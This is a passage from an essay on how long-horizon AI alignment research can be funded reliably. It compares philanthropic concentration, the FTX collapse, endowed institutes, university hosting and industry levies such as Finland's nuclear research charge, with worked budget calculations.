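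Even so, the comparison is a good reason to look at a grant's conditions as well as the funder's reputation. NIH is far older than most foundations, but an NIH researcher whose project fails may lose the next grant. A researcher trying to define corrigibility will probably produce several definitions that do not work. If the funder treats each one as a failure, the researcher has a strong reason to choose an easier problem, and the programme can lose its long-term work without anyone deciding to redirect it.

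HHMI also gave scientists time to adjust if their support ended. It appointed them for five years at a time and normally gave those it did not reappoint two more years of reduced funding. An alignment funder could go further by promising five years of support and adding another year after each satisfactory review. For the 40-person team, it would have to keep about £60 million committed. Trustees who changed their minds could still end the support, but the researchers would have several years to find another funder or bring their work to a point where others could continue it.

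Long commitments leave a foundation with less money for new work. The Rockefeller Foundation's bills for ending its 1920s programmes peaked in 1934 and 1935, just as demand for new grants was rising. The trustees were so worried that they appointed two committees to estimate what the old commitments would cost. If those commitments had been larger, Weaver might have had no money for molecular biology.

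## How dependable is philanthropic money for alignment research?

Most philanthropic money for alignment research comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They give it through Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. If they lost interest or lost much of their fortune, alignment researchers could face the same trouble nuclear policy groups faced when the MacArthur Foundation left their field.

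Philanthropic funding is growing very quickly for now. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an independent list from the summer of 2026, compares Coefficient with other funders.

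| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1,000 million | Tuna and Moskovitz |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Donors it advises |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Its stake in OpenAI |
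| Seven others | $59 million | $150 million | Various |

These amounts are rough and may count money twice when one funder passes it through another. They also cover AI safety in general, so long-horizon alignment research gets only part of the money.

Coefficient supplied about 72% of the 2025 total. To replace that money, the other funders would have had to give 3.6 times as much as they did. In the nuclear field, the other funders would have had to give 1.8 times as much after MacArthur left. If the 2026 forecasts are right, Coefficient's share will fall to 56%, mainly because Longview and the OpenAI Foundation are giving much more.

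Not all the funders on the list are independent. One of the seven smaller funders, Lightcone Commons, gets part of its initial money from Tallinn and Moskovitz. Coefficient also advises dozens of other AI safety funders, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post by its staff. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in the field. If a few of them changed their minds, they could redirect a large part of the field.

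One such change has already happened. According to the recruiting post, as Coefficient's staff came to expect advanced AI sooner, they spent more of their time finding people to fill particular gaps. They closed an open call for proposals to make time for this. This left researchers with one fewer place to send ideas that nobody at Coefficient had thought of and that would take a long time to pay off.

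Coefficient is also becoming less dependent on its founding donors. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research centre, that other donors provided over $200 million of the money Coefficient directed in 2025. That was about a fifth of the just over $1 billion it directed across all causes (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). But Tuna also said that she and Moskovitz are approaching a spend-down rate, at which their giving would eventually exhaust their funds. A programme that needs 25 years of support will probably have to find another funder before it finishes.

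Some groups try to spread the risk across several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes how one research nonprofit raised its money for 2025 this way, partly to "weather funding environment changes". Its five principal supporters include Coefficient and a fund backed by an association of AI companies. How well this protects FAR.AI depends on how much each supporter gave.

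MIRI is the best evidence that donors can sustain theoretical work for a long time. MIRI (2025) says it focused on technical research from 2000 to about 2022, nearly as long as one of Soares's 25-year pieces. Its leaders then chose to end that focus. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists a handful of donors who gave at least $500,000, including Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and several people who had made money from the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

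Gifts like these come irregularly. One anonymous Ethereum investor gave in 2018 and 2021, and a different one gave in 2026. In 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, hoping for $6 million, and raised just over $1.8 million. SFF had offered to match the first $1.6 million. Even if the $1.8 million doesn't include that match, MIRI got little more than half of what it hoped for.

### The FTX Future Fund

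In 2022, alignment researchers briefly had another very large funder. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund that February. According to Fortune (2022), the fund planned to give at least $100 million, and perhaps $1 billion, in its first year. By 1 September it had awarded $160 million across all its causes.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the fund's staff resigned the same day. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from FTX's customers, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. According to a Reuters report summarised by the ABI, an association of bankruptcy specialists, some university researchers never received money the fund had promised them, and others tried to return their grants before a court could order them to.

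Grants paid in instalments were especially exposed. The news organisation ProPublica had a grant from a related foundation, Building a Stronger Future, and learned after the collapse that the payments due in April 2023 and April 2024 were on hold. Its leaders told staff they would use other resources to continue the work, but a small research group might not have any.

Researchers who had already received their money could not be sure of keeping it. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* explains that American law lets a bankrupt company reclaim payments from the 90 days before it filed, in this case since 13 August. FTX had two years to file such claims. In February 2023 it asked recipients to return the money by the end of the month, though no Future Fund grantee had received a formal demand by then.

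Some FTX grantees eventually repaid their grants in full. According to *EV updates*, the charity group Effective Ventures paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, equal to all the money it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, not just in the 90 days before the bankruptcy. Effective Ventures said the settlement would let its projects raise money without donors fearing that their gifts would go to FTX's creditors.

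Alignment research lost less from FTX's collapse than some totals suggest. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* cites a New York Times report that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. One company, Anthropic, received $500 million of this. The Future Fund had earmarked $30 million for AI safety.

FTX was also an extreme case, because the money turned out to belong to other people. If a donor's shares merely fall in price, nobody can reclaim the grants already paid, but the donor may be unable to pay the next instalment. A promise of 25 annual payments therefore depends on the donor's finances in each of those years.

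### Three new institutes

Several of the people best placed to do long-horizon alignment research started independent institutes in 2026. The largest is Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly of AISI. It aims either to make faster progress towards alignment methods that deserve more confidence or to find the obstacles that make alignment hard. The second aim should help its theorists, because a proof that an approach cannot work would count as a result.

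Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far is the $160 million it has promised Resolution. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmed grant. Coefficient is the only funder for now, but Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it can show results.

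Resolution plans to pay well above normal nonprofit and academic salaries and to use a lot of computing power for AI-assisted theory. If it spent a hypothetical $30 million a year, which would pay for about 75 researchers at the £300,000 each assumed earlier, the base grant would last 3.6 years and the full grant 5.3 years.

It could instead invest the $108 million and spend 4% of it each year. That would give it $4.3 million a year, enough for about 11 researchers, for as long as the investments kept up with inflation. If *C* is the yearly cost and *p* the payout rate, the endowment it needs is

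E = C / p

so spending $30 million a year at a 4% payout rate requires $750 million. Coefficient expects to commit more than that to AI safety in 2026 alone. It could afford to endow one such institute, but it would have to give up most of its other AI safety grants for the year.

The Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) is much smaller. Coefficient approved $10 million for the institute 12 days after their first conversation. Its scientific director, Jacob Tsimerman, won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and then took leave from the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) describes a plan to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester.

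Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reports that MAISI is independent of any larger institution and will hold its first full research semester from January 2027. Tsimerman, the mathematician in the article, treats the work as a race and plans to publish through lecture notes and blogs where peer review would be too slow. The semester resembles CIFAR's support for neural networks, because it lets mathematicians with university posts try a new subject without giving up a secure job. A semester is far too short for the research itself, but some of the visitors may continue it when they go home.

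The third institute, RESI, works on provable safety. It seeks public donations through its page on a donation site, *Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI)*, which lists the Edward Charles Foundation as RESI's host. In such an arrangement, an established charity usually handles a new group's donations, which lets the group start quickly. RESI plans to run a visitor programme and working groups on subjects such as verification and legal mechanisms.

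None of the three institutes has the product deadlines that company teams have, and ministers cannot set their priorities. But Resolution and MAISI both began with money from Coefficient. If Coefficient's donors withdrew their support, both institutes would need new funding at the same time, and they might apply to the same people.

### The money that may come from AI companies

The replacement could come from people who have become rich through AI. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to OpenAI, held 26% of the company, a stake worth about $220 billion in May. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company has promised generous matching of employees' donations. KQED reports that Anthropic itself has pledged 5% of its shares, which would be worth $75 billion at its November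 listing price.

Ransohoff put the combined philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees at roughly $370 billion. If they gave away 10% a year, that would be $37 billion. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, rounded this up to about $40 billion in an interview (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*) and compared it to four or five Gates Foundations. It would still be less than a tenth of what Americans already give each year.

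The projection covers every cause, from malaria to animal welfare. It also depends on guesses about the value of the shares and how quickly donors will give. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger warned that the companies' valuations could be volatile and that the range of possible outcomes was much wider than a single figure suggests.

In the same discussion, the political theorist Rob Reich doubted that the donors would give so quickly. Even in earlier periods of great new wealth, he said, rich people gave away only about 1% or 1.5% a year. He also worried about donor-advised funds, which let donors take a tax deduction immediately and decide later where the money goes. The law sets no minimum payout for these accounts. Berger replied that they seem to pay out about 20% a year on average, but Reich pointed out that many accounts could still be paying out almost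 nothing.

The payout rate matters a great deal for a small field. If long-horizon alignment research gets 1% of the new giving, a 10% payout rate would provide $370 million a year, enough for about 12 institutes that each spend $30 million. A 1% payout rate would provide $37 million a year, enough for one.

So far the OpenAI Foundation is closer to Reich's figure than to Ransohoff's. In March it pledged at least $1 billion, according to Fortune's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion* (2026). If it spends $1 billion in 2026, that will be less than 0.5% of what its stake was worth in May. One year is a poor guide, because a new foundation has to hire people before it can give much away. It had two staff members working on AI safety, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Their programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so alignment theorists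 will have to compete with those areas for funding.

Some funders also have a conflict of interest. A foundation that owns a quarter of OpenAI would lose money if its grantees showed that OpenAI's approach to alignment could not work and investors believed them. Donors whose wealth comes from Anthropic would be in a similar position. Berger says that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and it gave many of its AI safety grants before Anthropic's wealth was available. But Coefficient would find it harder to show its independence if most of its money eventually came from Anthropic's founders and employees.

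### When AI shares fall

TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that most of this wealth consists of shares in AI companies, so the money for independent scrutiny of AI will shrink if those shares fall. The older money may not be entirely safe either, because Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, is now spending heavily on AI.

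Suppose a donor gave the entire $750 million endowment from the earlier example in AI shares. If the shares lost 80% of their value, the endowment would be worth $150 million, and a 4% payout would provide $6 million a year instead of $30 million. The institute could keep 15 of its 75 researchers.

An institute can avoid much of this risk by selling donated shares and investing the money more widely. If it had sold half of them before the fall, and the new investments had held their value, it would still have $450 million and could spend $18 million a year. But it can protect only what it has already received. Founders who have pledged to give shares over the next 20 years will have less to give if the price collapses, and an institute that relies on a series of grants has no shares to sell.

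Having several funders helps less if they all depend on the same shares. Suppose each of three funders has a 20% chance of supporting a programme for 25 years. The chance that at least one will do so is 49% if their outcomes are independent, but only 20% if they always succeed or fail together.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. Let *q* be the chance that no crash or other shared shock ends all the support, *p* each funder's overall chance of lasting, and *n* the number of funders. If nothing else links them, the chance that at least one lasts is

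P = q × (1 − (1 − p/q)^n)

as long as *q* is at least as large as *p*. The table shows this for a *p* of 20%.

| Chance of avoiding a shared shock | Three funders | Ten funders |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (independent) | 49% | 89% |
| 50% | 39% | Just under 50% |
| 20% (all fail together) | 20% | 20% |

If there is a 50% chance of a shock that hits every funder whose wealth depends on AI shares, adding more such funders cannot raise the programme's chance of staying funded above 50%. Adding a fourth funder whose wealth is unrelated to AI, and who is no more reliable than the others, raises that chance from 39% to 51%. An institute looking for long-term support should therefore value such a donor more than another AI founder with the same amount to give.

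### Would it matter if AI stalled?

One reply is that the money would disappear only when it is needed less. AI shares would probably fall furthest if AI stopped improving, in which case dangerous systems would be further away and funders could reasonably spend less on preventing them.

But AI shares can fall even while AI keeps improving. Companies may borrow too much to build data centres, or compete so hard that customers get most of the benefit. A cheaper rival could make today's leading companies less valuable without making AI any less dangerous. A government could also limit what companies may sell. Such a pause would give alignment researchers more time, but it might reduce their funding unless somebody had set the money aside beforehand.

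The reply is also weaker for long-horizon research than for other alignment work. A 25-year programme can finish in time only if AI beyond human level takes at least that long to arrive, which is more likely if AI stalls. Funders would then have less money in the future where the programme could help than in the one where it finishes too late.

Suppose a boom and a stall are equally likely, and an institute will have $30 million a year in a boom and $6 million in a stall. Its expected budget is $18 million a year. But if its research takes 25 years and AI cannot speed it up, the programme is likely to be useful only in the stall, so planners should give more weight to the $6 million than to the $18 million.

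Six million dollars might be enough for the most important work. In Soares's example, the 25-year pieces need only four people, who would cost $1.6 million a year. An institute that lost 80% of its income could keep them and postpone the other work if it had decided in advance to protect the long-term projects. Under pressure, managers might instead keep the projects that have results to show the next donor.

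### The case for spending now

Coefficient Giving, by contrast, has moved towards larger and faster grants. Its staff now think AI capable of transforming society may arrive within a few years. They also expect new donors and want organisations to be ready for them. Because hiring takes time, they think the same money is worth more to a group today than in two years.

Some of the new institutes agree. Resolution's leaders argue that AI systems have only recently become able to make real progress on theory, so a large team can now do work that would have been too slow before. RESI argues that people are still deciding how the most capable systems will work, and that groundwork is hardest to lay once a crisis has begun. Reich also argued in the Asterisk discussion that donors who expect AI to make the world very rich within 10 or 20 years should spend sooner, because fewer causes may need charitable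 money later.

These are good reasons for spending most of the money soon. They fit the earlier calculation in which AI help from year 3 shortens a 25-year programme to between 7.4 and 16.2 years. But at $30 million a year, Resolution's full grant would run out in less than 7.4 years, so Resolution would need at least one renewal even in the most optimistic case. Coefficient's other large AI grants don't last any longer. It has recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI.

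Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, reports that Tuna, Moskovitz and Coefficient have made a much larger commitment to global health, of $4.5 billion from 2026 to 2028. The commitment also lasts only three years, but it covers a whole set of programmes, so the organisation that chooses them can plan beyond any single grant. A similar commitment to alignment theory would let researchers change projects without finding a new funder.

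Rapid growth can also leave newcomers short of grants once it stops, as happened after NIH's budget doubled. Coefficient's yearly commitments to AI safety will have grown about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. An influx of money from Anthropic and OpenAI could prevent a shortage, but a fall in the price of AI shares would make one worse.

A funder can spend most of its money quickly and still reserve some in case it is wrong about when the research will be needed. If Coefficient set aside $100 million of the $1 billion it expects to commit in 2026 and invested it outside AI, a 4% payout would provide $4 million a year. That would support about ten theorists indefinitely if the investments kept up with inflation. The other $900 million could fund work that may be needed within a few years.

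## Can universities, endowed institutes or industry levies do better?

Ten theorists with permanent funding would still need an employer, and a donor who employed them directly could also dismiss them. Universities and endowed institutes give researchers some protection from the people who fund them. An industry levy, a compulsory charge reserved for a purpose such as research, instead makes it hard for the funders to stop paying.

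### Secure jobs and short grants

A tenured professor can spend 25 years on corrigibility, and the university can't dismiss her for choosing it. But tenure secures only her own salary. Her students, junior researchers and computing usually depend on grants of three to five years, so she loses her group if her subject goes out of fashion. To get tenure, she also first has to publish work that her department recognises as good.

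A theorist can manage with a few students and a whiteboard, but an interpretability researcher needs computing power and access to the newest models, which tenure doesn't provide.

Block funding, which an institution can spend as it chooses, might fill some of the gaps between grants. Japan is a good place to study it because professors there have used both block funding and competitive grants. *Funding model and creativity in science* (Wang, Lee and Walsh, 2018) analysed 1,399 survey responses from Japanese scientists about the projects behind papers published between 2001 and 2006. It counted a project as competitively funded if at least a quarter of its money came from competitive sources.

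They measured a paper's novelty by how unusual its combinations of references were. If *N(i,j)* is the number of times that papers in a given year cite journals *i* and *j* together, *N(i)* and *N(j)* are the numbers of pairs that include each journal, and *N* is the number of all pairs, then

commonness = N(i,j) × N / (N(i) × N(j))

A value of 1 means that papers cite the two journals together as often as expected by chance. For each paper, Wang and colleagues took the value at the 10th percentile of its journal pairs, so a paper counts as novel if its least common pairs are very rare.

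Wang and colleagues found that competitively funded papers were on average more novel than block-funded ones, although they had expected the opposite, as many critics of grant review do. But this held only for high-status researchers, such as senior and male scientists. Among junior and female researchers, block-funded work was more novel. Wang and colleagues suggest that reviewers tolerate unusual ideas from scientists with a reputation, while newcomers have to propose something safe.

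The comparison doesn't show that the funding caused the difference, because scientists may choose which ideas to submit to reviewers and which to pursue with money they already have. It also includes only published papers, so it leaves out projects that produced none. An unusual list of references is only a rough sign of an original idea. Still, the result matters for alignment, where many researchers are young. Goldwasser can probably persuade a review panel to fund an unfamiliar theory, but her students may not be able to.

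Block funding can be useful even in small amounts. Each Japanese professor's unit received about $25,000 a year for research, which would pay for roughly three weeks of a full-time researcher at the cost assumed earlier. The money was still useful because the university already paid the salaries. CIFAR's support for neural networks was useful for the same reason.

But block funding also depends on a government budget. Japan began moving from block funding towards competitive grants in 2004. *Japanese Science Policies and Their Impacts on Scientific Research* (2025) argues that this shift has undermined the country's long-term research. A professor there could keep tenure and still lose the small, unconditional budget that let her try things.

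### An institute with money it could not spend

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed after 19 years, despite generous funding and a host university more than 900 years old. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, initially for three years, to study large questions about humanity's future. It hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, when few universities took the subject seriously. Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose arguments about the timing of such research were discussed earlier, both worked there.

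Money was scarce at first. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that staff sometimes had to research less relevant subjects to pay the bills. That changed after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Open Philanthropy gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. The institute grew to about 40 people.

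Much of the larger grant was never spent. The faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring, and in 2020 it stopped the institute from hiring or raising money. Senior researchers left, and so did most of a promising group of junior ones. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

Sandberg, who worked there almost from the beginning, blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". One administrator counted 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had approved it. Sandberg also blames the institute for putting too little effort into its relationship with the faculty, making serious mistakes in dealing with other parts of the university, and keeping an informal structure after it had grown too large for one. Oxford's side of the story is mostly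 missing, as the university's statement, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *FHI Future of Humanity Institute has shut down 2005 2024*, praises the institute's contribution and gives no reason for closing it.

A bigger grant would not have helped. One of the institute's teams, the Governance of AI Program, survived because it left. By then the largest group, it became an independent organisation in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions, and it still runs as the Centre for the Governance of AI. A funder who wants a university to host a 25-year programme should therefore settle in advance who can hire and whether the money can follow the researchers if they move, even though neither question looks important when a grant begins and everyone is on good terms.

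FHI could offer little job security even in its best years. Because Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss people, the institute hired on contracts of two or three years and extended perhaps 30% of them. Sandberg thinks the short contracts let FHI take chances on unusual people. Although the institute had received £13.3 million, he also concludes that long-term funding with fewer restrictions is worth more than large sums.

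### Appointing people for life

The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey, has no host institution, so it avoids a host's bureaucracy. Louis Bamberger and his sister Caroline Bamberger Fuld founded it in 1930 with $5 million from the sale of their department store. It is funded mainly by income from its endowment, along with gifts and grants. Its roughly 30 permanent professors have no teaching duties and choose their own problems, and it hosts more than 200 visiting scholars a year.

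This suits serial research in mathematics well. Vladimir Voevodsky, a permanent professor from 2002, had won the Fields Medal for work in algebraic geometry. He then turned to rebuilding the foundations of mathematics so that computers could check proofs more easily. He didn't need a grant committee's permission to change fields, and the visitor programme let him bring dozens of people to Princeton for a year to work on the problem.

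Permanent professors also have a large say in who joins them, which makes it harder to bring in new subjects. In 1973 many of the institute's professors, especially the mathematicians, opposed the appointment of the sociologist Robert Bellah because they thought his work was too weak. The director and trustees overruled them, but Bellah never took up the post. Earlier, John von Neumann had built one of the first modern computers at the institute, against the wishes of colleagues who thought engineering did not belong there. The endowment protected the institute from outside pressure, but it did not protect this new line of work, which depended on von Neumann. The institute closed the project in the late 1950s, after he had left.

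Germany's Max Planck Society, which runs more than 80 institutes, changes subjects more deliberately. It looks for an outstanding scientist, appoints that person as a director until retirement, and lets the director choose the research and the staff. Outside experts review each institute every few years, and a director can lose resources after a poor review. Most of the society's budget comes from government block funding, not an endowment. The federal government and the states contribute roughly equal shares, and the society decides how to divide the money.

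The society makes its main decision about an institute when a director retires. It can appoint someone in the same field, choose a new field or close the institute. In 2011 it turned its institute for metals research in Stuttgart, which dated from the 1920s, into one for intelligent systems, with a second site in Tübingen. It gave less time to an institute at Starnberg, where the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker and the philosopher Jürgen Habermas studied how science and technology were changing the conditions of life, including the danger of nuclear war. After Weizsäcker retired in 1980 and Habermas resigned the next year, the society closed the institute.

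A director appointed at 42 could see a 25-year programme through to retirement at 67. One appointed at 52 would retire after 15 years, and the successor would be free to drop the work. The society therefore protects a programme unusually well while its director remains, but gives unfinished work very little protection after the director leaves.

The society's public funding is also more predictable than most. The federal and state governments have agreed to raise it by 3% a year from 2021 to 2030, a ten-year commitment compared with four years for AISI's budget. However, German prices rose by considerably more than 3% in both 2022 and 2023.

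Appointments for life are especially risky in a field as unsettled as alignment. Einstein spent his two decades at Princeton largely on a unified theory of physics that did not work out, while most of his colleagues moved on. This could do little harm to physics, because thousands of others were working on it, but a small field could suffer more. Suppose an institute had appointed ten directors in 2025 for their skill at separating the concepts that share a neuron. If Cammarata is right, much of their expertise would have lost its value within a year. Nobody could have made them change direction, though they might have been able to.

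Making one or two such appointments every few years would reduce this risk, because later appointments could reflect what researchers had learned. It would also spread out the retirements. But a new institute would then take a decade or more to reach full size.

### Finland's charge on nuclear operators

Both kinds of institute still have to find the money in the first place. Finland has made its nuclear industry pay for safety research since Parliament added a charge to the Nuclear Energy Act in 2003. According to the English translation on the legal database Finlex, the charge was originally meant to ensure that the authorities had enough expertise to judge new safety questions that nobody could have foreseen. This resembles the argument for paying alignment theorists before anyone knows exactly what problems they will have to solve.

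The law sets the rates. Operators pay according to their reactors' heat output, plus a small percentage of the estimated future cost of dealing with their nuclear waste. Parliament has changed the rates several times. Finlex's *Laki ydinenergialain muuttamisesta* (2021) laid down rates up to 2032, but Parliament has since passed a new Nuclear Energy Act, whose text is in Eduskunta's *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 110/2026 vp* (2026). The government intended the new law to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *Finland looks to reform nuclear energy legislation*. The table shows what an operator with 3,000 megawatts of heat output would pay under each set of rates.

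| Rates | Yearly charge on output | For 3,000 megawatts | Charge on waste costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | €570 per megawatt | €1.71 million | 0.13% |
| 2021–2025 | €390 per megawatt | €1.17 million | 0.10% |
| 2026–2032, as planned in 2021 | €320,000 plus €285 per megawatt | €1.18 million | 0.09% |
| New act | €270,000 plus €240 per megawatt | €0.99 million | 0.07% |

For this operator, the charge on output will have fallen by 42% since 2020, before adjusting for inflation. The fund's total income may not fall as much, because it also depends on how many reactors Finland has. But the table shows how a levy can weaken without anyone abolishing it. The new act doubles the main rates for plants that use technology not yet common in Finland, so a company that introduces an unfamiliar design pays more towards understanding it.

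The money goes to the National Nuclear Waste Management Fund, which the economy ministry oversees but which is outside the state budget. It keeps the research money separate from the much larger sums it holds for waste. In 2023 the fund collected about €7.84 million for research and granted €8.0 million to projects in the national programme SAFER2028, according to a press release distributed by Public (2024). That would pay for a little over half of Soares's 40-person team.

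The fund chooses projects from applications. Its board, which the government appoints for three years at a time, decides on any grant above €200,000. Under the 2021 rules, the fund had to ask the nuclear safety regulator for its opinion first. The new act requires it to ask the ministry and the operators too, so the operators, who pay into the fund, can comment on which research is chosen but can't vote on it.

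Both versions forbid grants for work directly connected with licensing or supervising a particular plant. Operators must already pay for their own safety case, and without this rule they could recover part of the cost from a fund meant for something else. The law also favours research whose results many people can use.

The arrangement is less suited to research that takes decades. The new act requires the fund to return each year's unspent money to the operators, including money it had promised to projects that turned out to cost less, so it can't build up a reserve. The act also no longer mentions higher education, which the 2021 law let the fund support. And under the 2021 law, the fund pays researchers only after they have spent the money. An established institute can wait to be reimbursed, but a new group of theorists would need to borrow a year's salaries.

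### Two American arrangements

The American gas industry created the Gas Research Institute in 1976. Pipeline companies chose whether to join, and members could add a small surcharge to the price of moving gas between states. No law set the surcharge, but members could add it only if the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved the institute's plans and budget each year. In the early 1990s the institute spent roughly $200 million a year. As with the fees that supported Bell Labs, the companies collected the money from customers who could not easily go elsewhere.

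From 1992 the commission opened the market by making pipelines separate the transport of gas from its sale, so that large customers could shop around. A pipeline that cut its prices to keep a customer might have to absorb the surcharge, and pipelines that had not joined the institute could charge less. In 1998 the commission approved a settlement that phased out the surcharge by 2004. The institute merged with another research body in 2000, and its successor has had to find voluntary sponsors.

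The surcharge ended just as some of the research was paying off. From its early years, the institute had helped fund work on extracting gas from shale and coal, alongside the Department of Energy and companies such as Mitchell Energy. American shale gas production took off in the 2000s. The surcharge lasted about 25 years, long enough to contribute to a major new source of energy, but the benefits came too late to help save the levy.

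The Health Effects Institute in Boston has had less legal power over its funders but has lasted longer. It studies the health effects of air pollution, and since 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry have each paid half of its core budget. No law requires carmakers to contribute, but they have a legal duty to ensure that their emission controls create no unreasonable risk to health, and both they and the EPA needed evidence that the other side would accept.

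One committee at the institute chooses the research, and another, which had no part in that choice, reviews the results. The institute publishes the results regardless of which side they favour. Its best-known project re-examined two studies that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths, after industry questioned the studies and the original researchers declined to release confidential data. In 2000 the institute's team largely confirmed the findings, which strengthened the case for rules that would cost its industry sponsors money.

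| Arrangement | Who pays | Legal hold | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland's research levy | Nuclear operators | A law that sets the rates | Parliament changes the law, or reactors close |
| Gas Research Institute | Gas customers, through pipelines that joined | A regulator's yearly approval | The regulator withdrew the surcharge |
| Health Effects Institute | EPA and the motor industry | Agreements with each side | Either side stops paying |

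The AI industry already has something like the last of these. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, with several philanthropists, started an AI Safety Fund of just over $10 million for outside researchers. But no regulator pays half of it, and AI companies have no equivalent of the carmakers' duty. If a law required them to show that people could control their most capable models, they would have a reason to pay for evidence that a sceptical government would believe. An institute funded jointly by a regulator and the companies would probably be better at settling disputes about current systems than at developing a theory for 2050, since both would want answers they could use.

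### Reserving a share of AI spending

The best-known proposal for AI would reserve a share of spending without creating a levy. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors, called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety. A third would be a very large increase, with the advantage that funding would grow with the industry.

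As a call to companies, it has no legal hold on anyone. Even if a government made it compulsory, each company would still control the money and decide what counted as safety. Let *R* be a company's AI research budget and *S* the part it already spends on safety. To reach one-third without cutting anything else, it must add

x = (R − 3S) / 2

A company that spends $500 million of its $10 billion budget on safety would have to add $4.25 billion. If it first reclassified $2 billion of existing work on reliability and customer feedback as safety, it would have to add only $1.25 billion, saving $1.50 for each dollar reclassified.

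Companies do respond to this kind of incentive. China gave large tax cuts to companies whose research spending exceeded a set share of their sales. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021), Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu estimated that about a quarter of the research spending those companies reported was other expenses relabelled as research. Relabelling would be easier in AI because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful, so an auditor could not easily tell which purpose the company had.

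Public funders could relabel work too, since "trustworthy AI" is a broad term. Even honest accounting would not protect long-horizon research, because a company could spend a third of its budget on valuable testing, monitoring and security, and nothing on work that takes ten years to pay off.

More recent proposals for charging AI companies have mostly had other purposes. In 2025 Dario Amodei suggested that companies might pay about 3% of their AI revenue to the government to help people who lose out from automation. That year Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator, proposed that AI companies pay into a fund for needs such as worker training and energy infrastructure. These purposes might win more votes than alignment theory would, so a general AI fund could easily leave theorists with nothing unless the law reserved a share for them.

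That part could be tiny. A 3% charge on Anthropic alone would raise about $2 billion a year at the company's third-quarter rate, and the 40-person team would need less than 1% of that. A separate levy for the team would be too small to affect AI companies' prices or where they operate.

Such a levy could follow Finland's law, which bases the charge on heat output because that is easier to check than spending on nuclear safety. Similarly, a charge on revenue from sales within a country, or on computing capacity, would be harder to manipulate than one based on what a company calls research. If every company that sold models in the country had to pay, none could undercut the others by staying out, as some pipeline companies did. A public fund could then choose the projects and refuse to pay for any test that a company must carry out before release. Applicants would still have an incentive to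 describe ordinary work as long-horizon research, but reviewers would see each proposal, while outsiders can't see how a company divides its budget.

Lawmakers should not copy Finland's rule on unspent money. An AI levy would probably raise the most money in a boom, when there are too few trained theorists to spend it well, and the least after a crash. A fund that could keep its surplus could use it to pay theorists in the lean years, although a growing reserve would also tempt any finance minister short of money.
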